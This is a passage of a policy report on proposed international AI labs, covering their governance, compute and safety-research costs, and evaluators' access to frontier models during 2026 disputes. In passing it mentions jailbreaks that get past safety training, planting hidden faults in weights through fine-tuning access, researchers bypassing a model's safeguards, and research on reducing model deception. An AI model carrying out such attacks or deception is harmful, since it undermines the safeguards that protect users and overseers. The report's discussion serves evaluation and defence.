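The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint considers a cheaper alternative, in which countries would use freely available models or copy advances a few months after the leaders make them. It rejects this for several reasons. A foreign company can restrict or withdraw its model, and even models with downloadable weights may come with limits on military or commercial use. Governments may stop companies from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. The leaders also earn money that pays for their next models, and their lead could grow quickly if AI learns to do AI research.

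The blueprint's "bridge powers" are countries with strong researchers and useful computing resources but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. They would fund many small exploratory projects and a few very large training runs, and look for methods that do not depend on matching American spending. The founders would decide whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally or publish the weights. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. It treats safety partly as a way to recruit, since many leading researchers dislike how companies develop AI and might move to a more responsible project.

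*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, proposes a more gradual plan and a more detailed constitution. The lab would strengthen Europe's economy from the start and be ready to work at the frontier later. It would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on foundational research, including interpretability and models with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. The Centre fears that without this minimum, resources would drift towards quick commercial results. Its definition of foundational research is fairly loose, because it also covers work to reduce factual errors in a model's answers, which any company selling a chatbot would want.

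Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, the founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would form the governing board and take the most important decisions, with advice from two independent groups of experts. Other countries could become partial members with access only to less sensitive work. The lab would publish the weights of its early models. As the models became more dangerous, it would first license the weights to approved firms, then keep them and let customers use the models only through its own service. The lab would decide in advance which new abilities would trigger tighter security or a change in its governance. This would spare the board from inventing rules in an emergency.

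In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) doubt that a research institution of this kind would make anything people use. They think such consortia have the wrong incentives for building products and too little access to capital. Public money has already produced several national language models with few users, and even Mistral, a French company, had less than 4 per cent of the chatbot market in France. They propose a "Public AI Company" that would unite existing companies and public labs from countries including Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Britain.

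The partners would jointly carry out pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Each national company would then adapt the shared model to local needs, own its version and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues would start with four labs and try to build demand for existing open models before developing a $2 billion frontier model. In a version described in Gulf Times, the joint lab would make its base models freely available to everyone.

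Dividing the work this way would make safety harder to control centrally. A national company that owned its version could retrain it and weaken the shared lab's safeguards, and free release would let anyone do the same. The proposal presents the same arrangement as an advantage, because no single country or organisation would control the technology. Both points are correct, so the design has to balance central control over safety against shared control of the technology.

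None of these labs could end a race. If the Oxford partnership paused for six months, American and Chinese companies would continue, and its members would become more dependent on them, which is the problem the partnership is supposed to solve. According to the blueprint, a public project has no shareholders demanding quick profits and can compete on reliability instead of speed. But governments that have spent billions on independence will also want results, probably before the next election. A competing lab might still improve safety by showing that a careful developer can succeed, by studying its own models without restriction, or by giving its members more influence over international rules. Each of these benefits requires the lab to stay reasonably close to the frontier, which gives it a reason to hurry.

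*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which belongs in this group because it would let other developers keep operating. If the Collaborative absorbed the AI Safety Project, the safety researchers would share a budget and managers with people whose job was to get models to more users.

### Rivals outside the lab

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of those may cheat. MAGIC relies on controlling chips, while Forethought adds trade and a share of the profits. Brundage expects member states to use their existing intelligence services to watch outsiders. He also thinks a large project would absorb ideas from researchers around the world and let only some of its own escape, so it would get more out of the same computing power than a rival could.

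China is the hardest case for this reply. Brundage notes that China is close behind in algorithms and is building its own chip industry, so an alliance without it could eventually face a competitor with equal computing power. The alliance's main advantage would then be its wider pool of talent, but rivals can hire talented people or steal their ideas.

Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same ability with less compute, so Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower MAGIC's compute limit over time. A lower limit would cover many more companies and universities and would be harder to enforce. The lab's own research might add to the problem. If its researchers found a way to get the same performance from a smaller model, an outsider could apply the method to a larger one. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore proposed reviewing findings before sharing them, even with member states.

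A lead may not protect the world from every danger either. If a certain level of ability is enough to design a biological weapon, another group that reaches that level could do so even if the joint lab is two years ahead. Brundage takes this possibility seriously, and answers that the lab could use its lead time and better models to strengthen defences. That may work against hacking, where defenders can repair software before an attack, but protecting people from a new disease requires vaccines, protective equipment and ventilation, which take longer to supply.

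### Who would control the lab

A successful joint lab could hold more power than most governments. Brundage suggests separating the technology's location from control over its use, as countries do when they give an electricity company a local monopoly but make it follow public rules. The more important a decision, the more groups would have to agree to it. People chosen at random could make some decisions, because a member with a secret AI project might otherwise vote to delay the joint one.

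Under Forethought's proposed voting rules, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could therefore take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to secure American participation, since the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls entirely.

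The first of these requirements may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares reserved for later investors, but without voting rights. If companies bought all of them and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or about 68 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. The only remaining check would then be the requirement that the other founders agree, and the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits that requirement. The omission is easy to correct in a draft but would be much harder to correct after the United States had joined on those terms.

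Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half of the computing power would be on American territory, but the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centres down. A host government that planned to seize the project would try to disable these switches first. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. This was not feasible in late 2024, when Brundage wrote that the protected areas of AI chips were too small for a full-sized model.

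*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes concentrating most frontier computing in a few facilities under one international organisation. Member states would keep the means to stop the organisation, from shared off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. The threat of being stopped might deter the organisation from abusing its power, but it also reintroduces the danger of armed conflict that led Goldstein and Salib to propose a joint lab.

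### Theft, slow decisions and a late start

Putting the most advanced research in one place gives spies a single target, but it also leaves fewer buildings to guard, and governments can provide better security than companies usually buy for themselves. Whether centralizing improves security overall depends on membership. Forethought lists an international project's larger number of participants as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project, because each member brings more people who could leak secrets.

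Dividing knowledge among separate teams would limit what any one person could steal. Brundage would test this approach but worries that too much of it would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and that a secretive project would look like an attempt to win the race. Secrecy can also slow research, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed institution. Slower progress would be especially serious for MAGIC, because the lab could not build more capable systems until its safety research succeeded.

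Joint projects are also slow to start, so the Centre for Future Generations would avoid a new treaty and use an existing form of EU partnership, the Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But the European Court of Auditors, whose findings the Centre cites, found that EuroHPC later struggled to recruit specialists and had added only 21 people, for a total staff of 36.

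Once the lab is running, its members could speed up decisions by giving its director more freedom or letting a simple majority decide. Forethought's rules would produce quick decisions because one country could usually make them alone, but this would weaken shared control. The harm from slow decisions also depends on whether the lab has competitors. A competing lab that lost a year would be a generation behind, while a year of negotiation might do little damage to a lab with a secure monopoly, and some of the delay could even be useful.

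Plans that merge or hire existing developers largely avoid a late start because they begin with frontier models and the people who made them. A new coalition has to assemble both. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that Europe has the industry and the money but lacks a frontier lab and the compute to train a model. Britain and Canada could bring researchers, Japan and South Korea could bring their place in the chip supply chain, and Norway or Australia could provide sites for data centres. The plan would therefore need several governments to stay committed, and Leicht warns that if any one left, it could destabilise the rest.

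The Oxford blueprint is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left their home countries long ago and now work for American companies, so it measures how many researchers the partnership could invite home, many of whom would decline. Researchers are also essential, and money cannot easily replace them. The blueprint gives the example of Meta, which had plenty of computing power and data but appeared to struggle to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading scientists.

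The paper adds that the investment would not be wasted if the partnership fell short, because members would still have trained staff, better datasets and new data centres. But it also argues that only models able to compete with the best would make member countries less dependent on others. A lab that only came close might be respectable industrial policy, but its members would still have to pay someone else to use the best model.

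## How much compute each mandate needs

How close a lab comes to the frontier depends largely on how much computing it can buy. For training, a simple rule gives a good first estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. For each token, the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the weights in use count. The rule leaves out some computation, such as generating practice attempts when developers train a model by trial and error.

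The cost estimates here assume that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The speed is about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The price is below the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses for the same chip.

### A frontier run and a research run

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the assumed speed, a run of this size takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs $700 million at rental prices. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 145,000 chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts the cost of Grok 4 lower, at $480 million, counting electricity and a share of the hardware's purchase price. The two estimates are reasonably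 close, since a rental price also has to cover the owner's profit.

Alignment researchers often need much smaller models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹), or 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. That requires about 15,000 chip-hours and costs about $30,000. The compute used to train Grok 4 could train more than 20,000 such models.

The $700 million covers only the run that worked. Developers also pay for failed runs and for the many smaller experiments they use to decide how to set up the large one, and the Oxford blueprint notes that a leading company may attempt several large projects a year. They also spend heavily on staff and pay experts to write and label training data, which is the most expensive data to obtain. Once the model is finished, every answer uses more computing, so serving costs rise with the number of users. A research model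 also has costs beyond the final run, but it doesn't have to be kept running for millions of people.

### The budget of a frontier lab

The Centre for Future Generations based its estimate of €30–35 billion over three years on an itemised total of €31.5 billion. The lab would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, for €13 billion. The network connecting them would cost another €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment €6.5 billion. Nearly four-fifths of the budget would go on equipment and buildings. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 each per year, would cost €4.5 billion over the three years. Energy would cost €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The energy figure looks high, since the Centre's stated assumptions about power use and prices give only about €0.9 billion, but the difference is small compared with the cost of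 the chips.

Those 400,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks, even at the speed assumed above, which is slow for their generation. In practice it would take longer, because the Centre would spread the chips over as many as five sites and the lab would need many of them for experiments.

Companies spend far more than the lab would. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so the lab's three-year budget would have covered about five months of Microsoft's spending. The Oxford blueprint reports that American companies together expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The lab's computing equipment would draw 470 megawatts across all its sites. By 2024, Amazon had bought a single data-centre site with a dedicated nuclear supply of about 1,000 megawatts,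 and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning one of 5,000 megawatts for the end of the decade. These comparisons overstate what a joint lab would need, because companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. A lab that licensed its models could leave most of the cost of serving customers to the licensees.

A harder problem is that the price of staying at the frontier keeps rising. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative extended past trends to project the cost of the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year, in billions of dollars:

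| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

On these figures, the leading cluster of 2028 would cost more than half of the Centre's three-year budget. The projection is deliberately simple and may be too low. The blueprint notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the blueprint's figure for that year. It also cites a forecast that clusters would cost hundreds of billions by 2028. A government would find it hard to set a budget from forecasts that differ this much, but it could be more confident that one large payment would not be enough. If the leading run grew 2.4 times more expensive each year, a lab with flat spending would soon fall behind.

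Better methods might reduce the compute a lab needs. Both the Centre and the Oxford blueprint cite DeepSeek, which came close to the leading models with far fewer resources. Prices also fall quickly once a capability exists. In 2024 OpenAI released a small model that performed about as well as the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. But the Centre notes that OpenAI had to build the larger models first to make such an efficient small one. Efficient methods therefore help a lab that is content to follow the frontier, but the leaders can use the same methods on bigger clusters.

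A lab with an exclusive mandate would face less pressure to match this spending. At the assumed prices, a run at the limit proposed for MAGIC, 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $1.4 million, and a run at Forethought's later limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.4 billion. If companies would otherwise train a model the size of Grok 4, the larger runs that Forethought wants would cost $2–7 billion each.

### What safety research costs

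Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, is cheap because somebody else has already paid for most of the training. By the same rule, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about three chip-hours and costs $6. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would raise the cost to about $600. Small jobs tend to use chips less efficiently, but most university groups could afford even several times that amount.

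Interpretability research can need very little compute or a great deal. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down another model's internal activity into components that people can, ideally, recognise as concepts. In one experiment in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training a single autoencoder took about 24 hours on one older chip, which would cost roughly $50. But each autoencoder covers only one place in a network, so a researcher needs many to follow a computation from beginning to end.

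For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of two small Google models and selected layers of a third. They used over a fifth of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training compute is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or $90,000 at the assumed prices. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of recorded model activity to disk, because storing it for up to 100 days usually cost no more than a tenth as much as generating it again.

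Google DeepMind's successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covered models of up to 27 billion parameters, stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and produced tools with more than a trillion parameters in total. Some of these tools examine several layers together, because a model may spread one concept across them. According to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), the obvious way of computing these tools takes four times the work when the number of layers doubles. Better software brought the growth close to proportional. Even so, the team trained tools spanning every layer for only the two smallest models, and covered four layers at a time in the others.

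Nobody outside the companies has paid for a comparable set of tools for a frontier model. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope used about 15 per cent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter model it examined. If the same proportion applied to Grok 4, the tools would cost about $100 million. This is a crude guess, because a lab could study fewer layers or use less text. But it suggests that a thorough study of a frontier model's internal activity could cost more than Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year.

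Training small models from scratch costs more than fine-tuning, but some questions require it. To learn whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model safer, for example, researchers have to train one version with the documents and one without, and repeat both to check that any difference is not due to chance. Three runs of each version with the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $180,000. Testing whether the result holds for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $3 million a run.

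At these prices, a safety-only lab that rented 5,000 chips all year would pay about $88 million. That would be enough to train 3,000 of the smaller research models or 30 of the larger ones. The Centre for Future Generations' frontier lab would cost more than a hundred times as much each year, though the safety lab's figure leaves out staff and fees for using companies' models.

### Paying to run tests

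Evaluations used to need little compute. Most consisted of fixed questions, and researchers found they could drop most of the questions and still learn nearly as much. Hugging Face reports that cutting the compute for one large collection of tests from 2022 by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking of the models almost unchanged.

Tests of agents are harder to shorten. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors, and every step costs money. One run of GAIA, a test of general research and web tasks, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, cost about $9,500. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. The most effective known method of selecting fewer tasks cuts the cost by only about half to two-thirds.

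Most of these figures cover one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how reliably an agent behaves. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate was 60 per cent in a single run but only 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Evaluators can save compute by stopping test runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts, before an agent has finished, whether it will succeed, and reports large savings with little change in success rates or rankings. This works well for comparing products but is riskier for safety tests, where the most important result may be a rare success that looked like a failure for most of the run.

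Safety researchers also cannot simply choose a cheaper model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks and found that the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5, which cost less than a fifth as much. A business would probably choose GPT-5.5, but an evaluator who has to find out whether Opus is dangerous must pay to run Opus.

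### What public machines can do

Public supercomputers are better suited to small research runs than to frontier training. In 2024 EuroHPC's machines had about 32,000 AI chips, most of an older generation. Germany has since added Jupiter, with 24,000. At the assumed speed, Jupiter would need about 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if it did nothing else. It could train the 7-billion-parameter research model in under 40 minutes, and a team with one per cent of the machine could do so in about two and a half days.

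The founders of EFAI are considering 100 million processor-hours a year. A Grok 4-sized run would use three and a half years of that allowance, but one year's allowance would train more than 6,000 of the research models. Europe's planned gigafactories would come closer to the frontier. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, five of them should have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, enough for one site to repeat the Grok 4 run in about five months. By then, according to the blueprint's projection, the leading run would cost almost six times as much as in 2025.

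Europe already has enough public chips for training small models and building interpretability tools, provided that safety researchers can get time on them and enough storage. Chips do not help much with testing closed models, which run on the developers' own servers. Researchers usually pay for those tests by the token, so a lab with a generous supercomputer allowance could still run out of money for evaluations. Hugging Face argues that universities and AI safety institutes are now limited more by their budgets than by their technical ability.

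### Longer tests and more agents

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much more compute an AI agent needs as tasks get longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent used to complete each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. If the trend holds, a task that takes a week of work would need billions. The relationship varies a good deal between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in software and hacking.

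Testing a model with too little compute can also make it look safer than it is. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the token limit on its shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14.

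Repeat runs of *AlphaLab* (2026), a system in which several agents run research projects together, used 74–97 million input tokens each and cost $50–70, or about 70 cents per million tokens. At that rate, a billion-token attempt at a week-long task would cost $700, and eight attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $560,000 for one model. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, the input tokens alone would cost $12 million before discounts. Evaluators would have to repeat the work for each important new model. Token prices will probably continue to fall, but AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so evaluators have a reason to raise their token limits as prices drop.

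Agents can also do the research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents spent a total of 800 hours looking for ways to train a stronger model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the experiment measured, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers working for a week. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each, including the cost of training models. At that price, a thousand agents running continuously for a year would cost about $190 million, roughly twice the British institute's budget.

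The low hourly price depends on the experiments being small. Anthropic's agents worked with models of 4 billion parameters or fewer and did not have to train them from scratch. A typical AlphaLab project runs 50 experiments for at most about $200 in tokens, not counting the chips. If each of those experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter research model from scratch, the chips would cost $1.5 million. Agents can propose and program experiments cheaply, so a lab that uses them will have many more experiments waiting for computing time.

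It can avoid some of this expense by testing ideas on small models first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents developed ways to reduce deception and other faults in one model, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a frontier model may be hundreds of times larger than a typical research model, so someone still has to check that the methods work at that scale. Anthropic expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, agents will add to the demand for long tests, which are already becoming one of the most expensive parts of safety work. Fine-tuning and small interpretability studies should remain affordable for almost any lab.

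## How a lab gets access to models it did not train

A lab with money for tests still needs access to the model, and the developers of most leading models control how much outsiders can learn about them. Evaluators usually distinguish three degrees of access. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings or permission to train it further. White-box access covers the weights, the internal computations and the records of how the developer made the model.

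*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches these degrees of access with the security risks they create. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google and after consulting 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. They found no agreement on how much access an evaluator needs, so if a treaty promised a joint lab "sufficient access", the parties could easily dispute what that meant. The treaty would be more useful if it specified which of the following six levels the lab gets.

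### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the lab uses the same product as everybody else. It can compare several companies' models and test whether their safeguards stop people who try to get round them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this kind of access, called black-box access, as the minimum for an informative audit, because auditors can easily repeat their questions and the answers show how the system behaves. The developer risks little, but a competitor that sends enough questions can train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models this way.

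Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit may need white-box access and information about the training process. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, evaluators with only black-box access can try a limited number of prompts, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge what caused an answer, because they do not know how the developer designed the model. The first 2024 paper also discusses when auditors need more than the minimum access, so the two papers disagree less than they might seem to.

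The second level removes the safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. An evaluator who asks the public version for help with a biological weapon learns whether the safeguards work, but not what the model could do without them. Anthropic offers both kinds of access commercially. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

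A developer that gives evaluators an unprotected model has to worry about stolen logins. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which thieves stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. An account left open after a project ends carries a similar risk, so access should expire on a fixed date. At this level of access, a developer may also disclose the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. Researchers can use these to detect small changes in behaviour that they would miss in the text alone, but the probabilities also help anyone who wants to train an imitation of the model.

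Fine-tuning lets researchers check whether a little extra training undoes a model's safeguards or brings out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. They can also train a known fault into a copy and see whether their tests detect it. An attacker with the same permission could plant a hidden fault, which would persist in the weights and affect everyone who uses the model later. A jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, by contrast has no effect after the session ends. A developer can contain the risk of a planted fault by giving the lab a separate copy that no customer will use.

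Interpretability researchers need a model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing a prompt) and often its weights. Hurel and colleagues class access to a selection of activations as grey-box access, so a lab could do some of this work without holding the weights. With that access alone, it could not follow a computation through the whole network or run its own copy. Having the full weights would allow both, but a single leak would give away the finished model. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

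To study how training shaped a model, researchers can use its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies the developer saved partway through training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when a dangerous ability first appeared, and searching the training data may help them find out why. They can also check whether the training data included the questions in a test. This access could reveal how the developer selects its data and trains its models, and a competitor that learned this could build something similar without stealing the model itself.

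At the last level of access, staff from the joint lab would work inside the company, where they could read internal test results, question the engineers and hear about models that the company has not yet offered to anyone for testing. The company could not fully revoke this access as it can an account, because visitors would remember what they had learned. A company's own employees pose the same risk. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the data centres where Google trains its models. A company would probably worry more about a visitor who will return to a lab funded by several governments.

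### What companies granted in 2026

Most government testing depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American AI safety institute examine their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that neither agreement was legally binding. The British and American institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI.

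Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its access has gone beyond the public products. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary projects in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems to help evaluate and strengthen the safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the British institute, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

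The terms of access are hard to compare from outside. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question to the British government about Gemini 3, which Google DeepMind had let the institute test before release. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests. A joint lab with several member states would find it hard to give this answer, because each member would want to know what the lab had seen.

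An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which the US government sees certain new models before any other partner does. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently. At the end of June, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, a large allocation of computing power for tests and research, and technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators.

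In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would match this. These commitments go further than lending staff to a government test. Lent staff can explain the model being tested, but an evaluator who works inside the company may learn that a more important model exists. The value of this access depends largely on details such as which meetings the evaluators may attend and whether they can publish what they find. A joint lab could ask to supply some of the evaluators, but it would have no right to insist.

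The European Union has a firmer legal basis. Its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, and can evaluate them or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which can include access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. The code does not define "sufficient", and RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

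### The two interruptions of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

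The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, although the letter did not explain the concern. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). One department had been able to close a model to the whole world within hours, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

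An order like this would affect a joint lab particularly severely. The definition Lutnick used covers organisations incorporated outside the United States as well as individual foreigners, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A lab founded by treaty and based in Geneva would need a licence, and so would most of its researchers, even if they worked in San Francisco. Embedded staff would lose access along with the company's foreign engineers.

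Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

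These doubts would not help a lab that wanted to study a model's internal workings. Harvard Law Review argues that a person who sends prompts never sees the weights and so probably receives no controlled technology, but that access to the weights themselves probably does count as a release of technology. The government's legal case would therefore be strongest against the access that interpretability research requires. A lab could lose white-box access under an order that a court would refuse to enforce against an ordinary subscriber.

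The first sign of the second interruption came in September, when Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's institute, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the British until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

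The White House's request concerned the order of testing, so the British institute could in principle still have tested models after the Americans. But pre-release testing has to finish before a model's release. If American officials finished their review the day before launch, the British institute would have one day, even though no one had refused it access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had now twice in a month declined to submit a model. The request alone had disrupted arrangements that the institute had spent three years building.

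On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Most joint labs could not copy this approach. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

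Britain is a close ally of the United States and has the best-funded institute of its kind. A joint lab might have more bargaining power if its members negotiated together, but it would include countries that the United States trusts less than Britain. If China were a member, American officials would presumably object to much more than the order of testing.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A lab can avoid these negotiations by studying open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On its own machines, it can inspect a model's activations, fine-tune the model and run it without filters. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that the lab has saved. According to Harvard Law Review, American export rules also exempt software that has spread widely. A freely downloadable model should fit this exemption more easily than Fable did. The download might not include training data or earlier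 checkpoints, so the lab may still know little about how the developer made the model.

The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less advanced. In May 2026 Epoch AI measured their lag behind the frontier at about four months. RUSI questions the evidence for the often-quoted lag of a few months, and the lag may vary by ability. In cybersecurity, some open models now come close to the leading models on standard tests, but closed models remain better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. An overall figure could therefore understate the lag in the abilities that worry governments most.

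Open models trail closed ones by four months, which is too long for a lab that wants to test models before release. By the time a comparable open model appears, customers have been using the closed one for months, and the developer may have replaced it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a successor in use by September, but an open model four months behind would not have matched Mythos 5 until October. The lab would also learn nothing about the closed model's own safeguards by testing the open one.

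The lag does give a joint lab a reason to test closed models early. If a closed model has a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities about four months later, and users can remove that model's safeguards. Governments could use the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences. But the lab can give them that warning only if it has access to closed models, which the fallback is supposed to make unnecessary.

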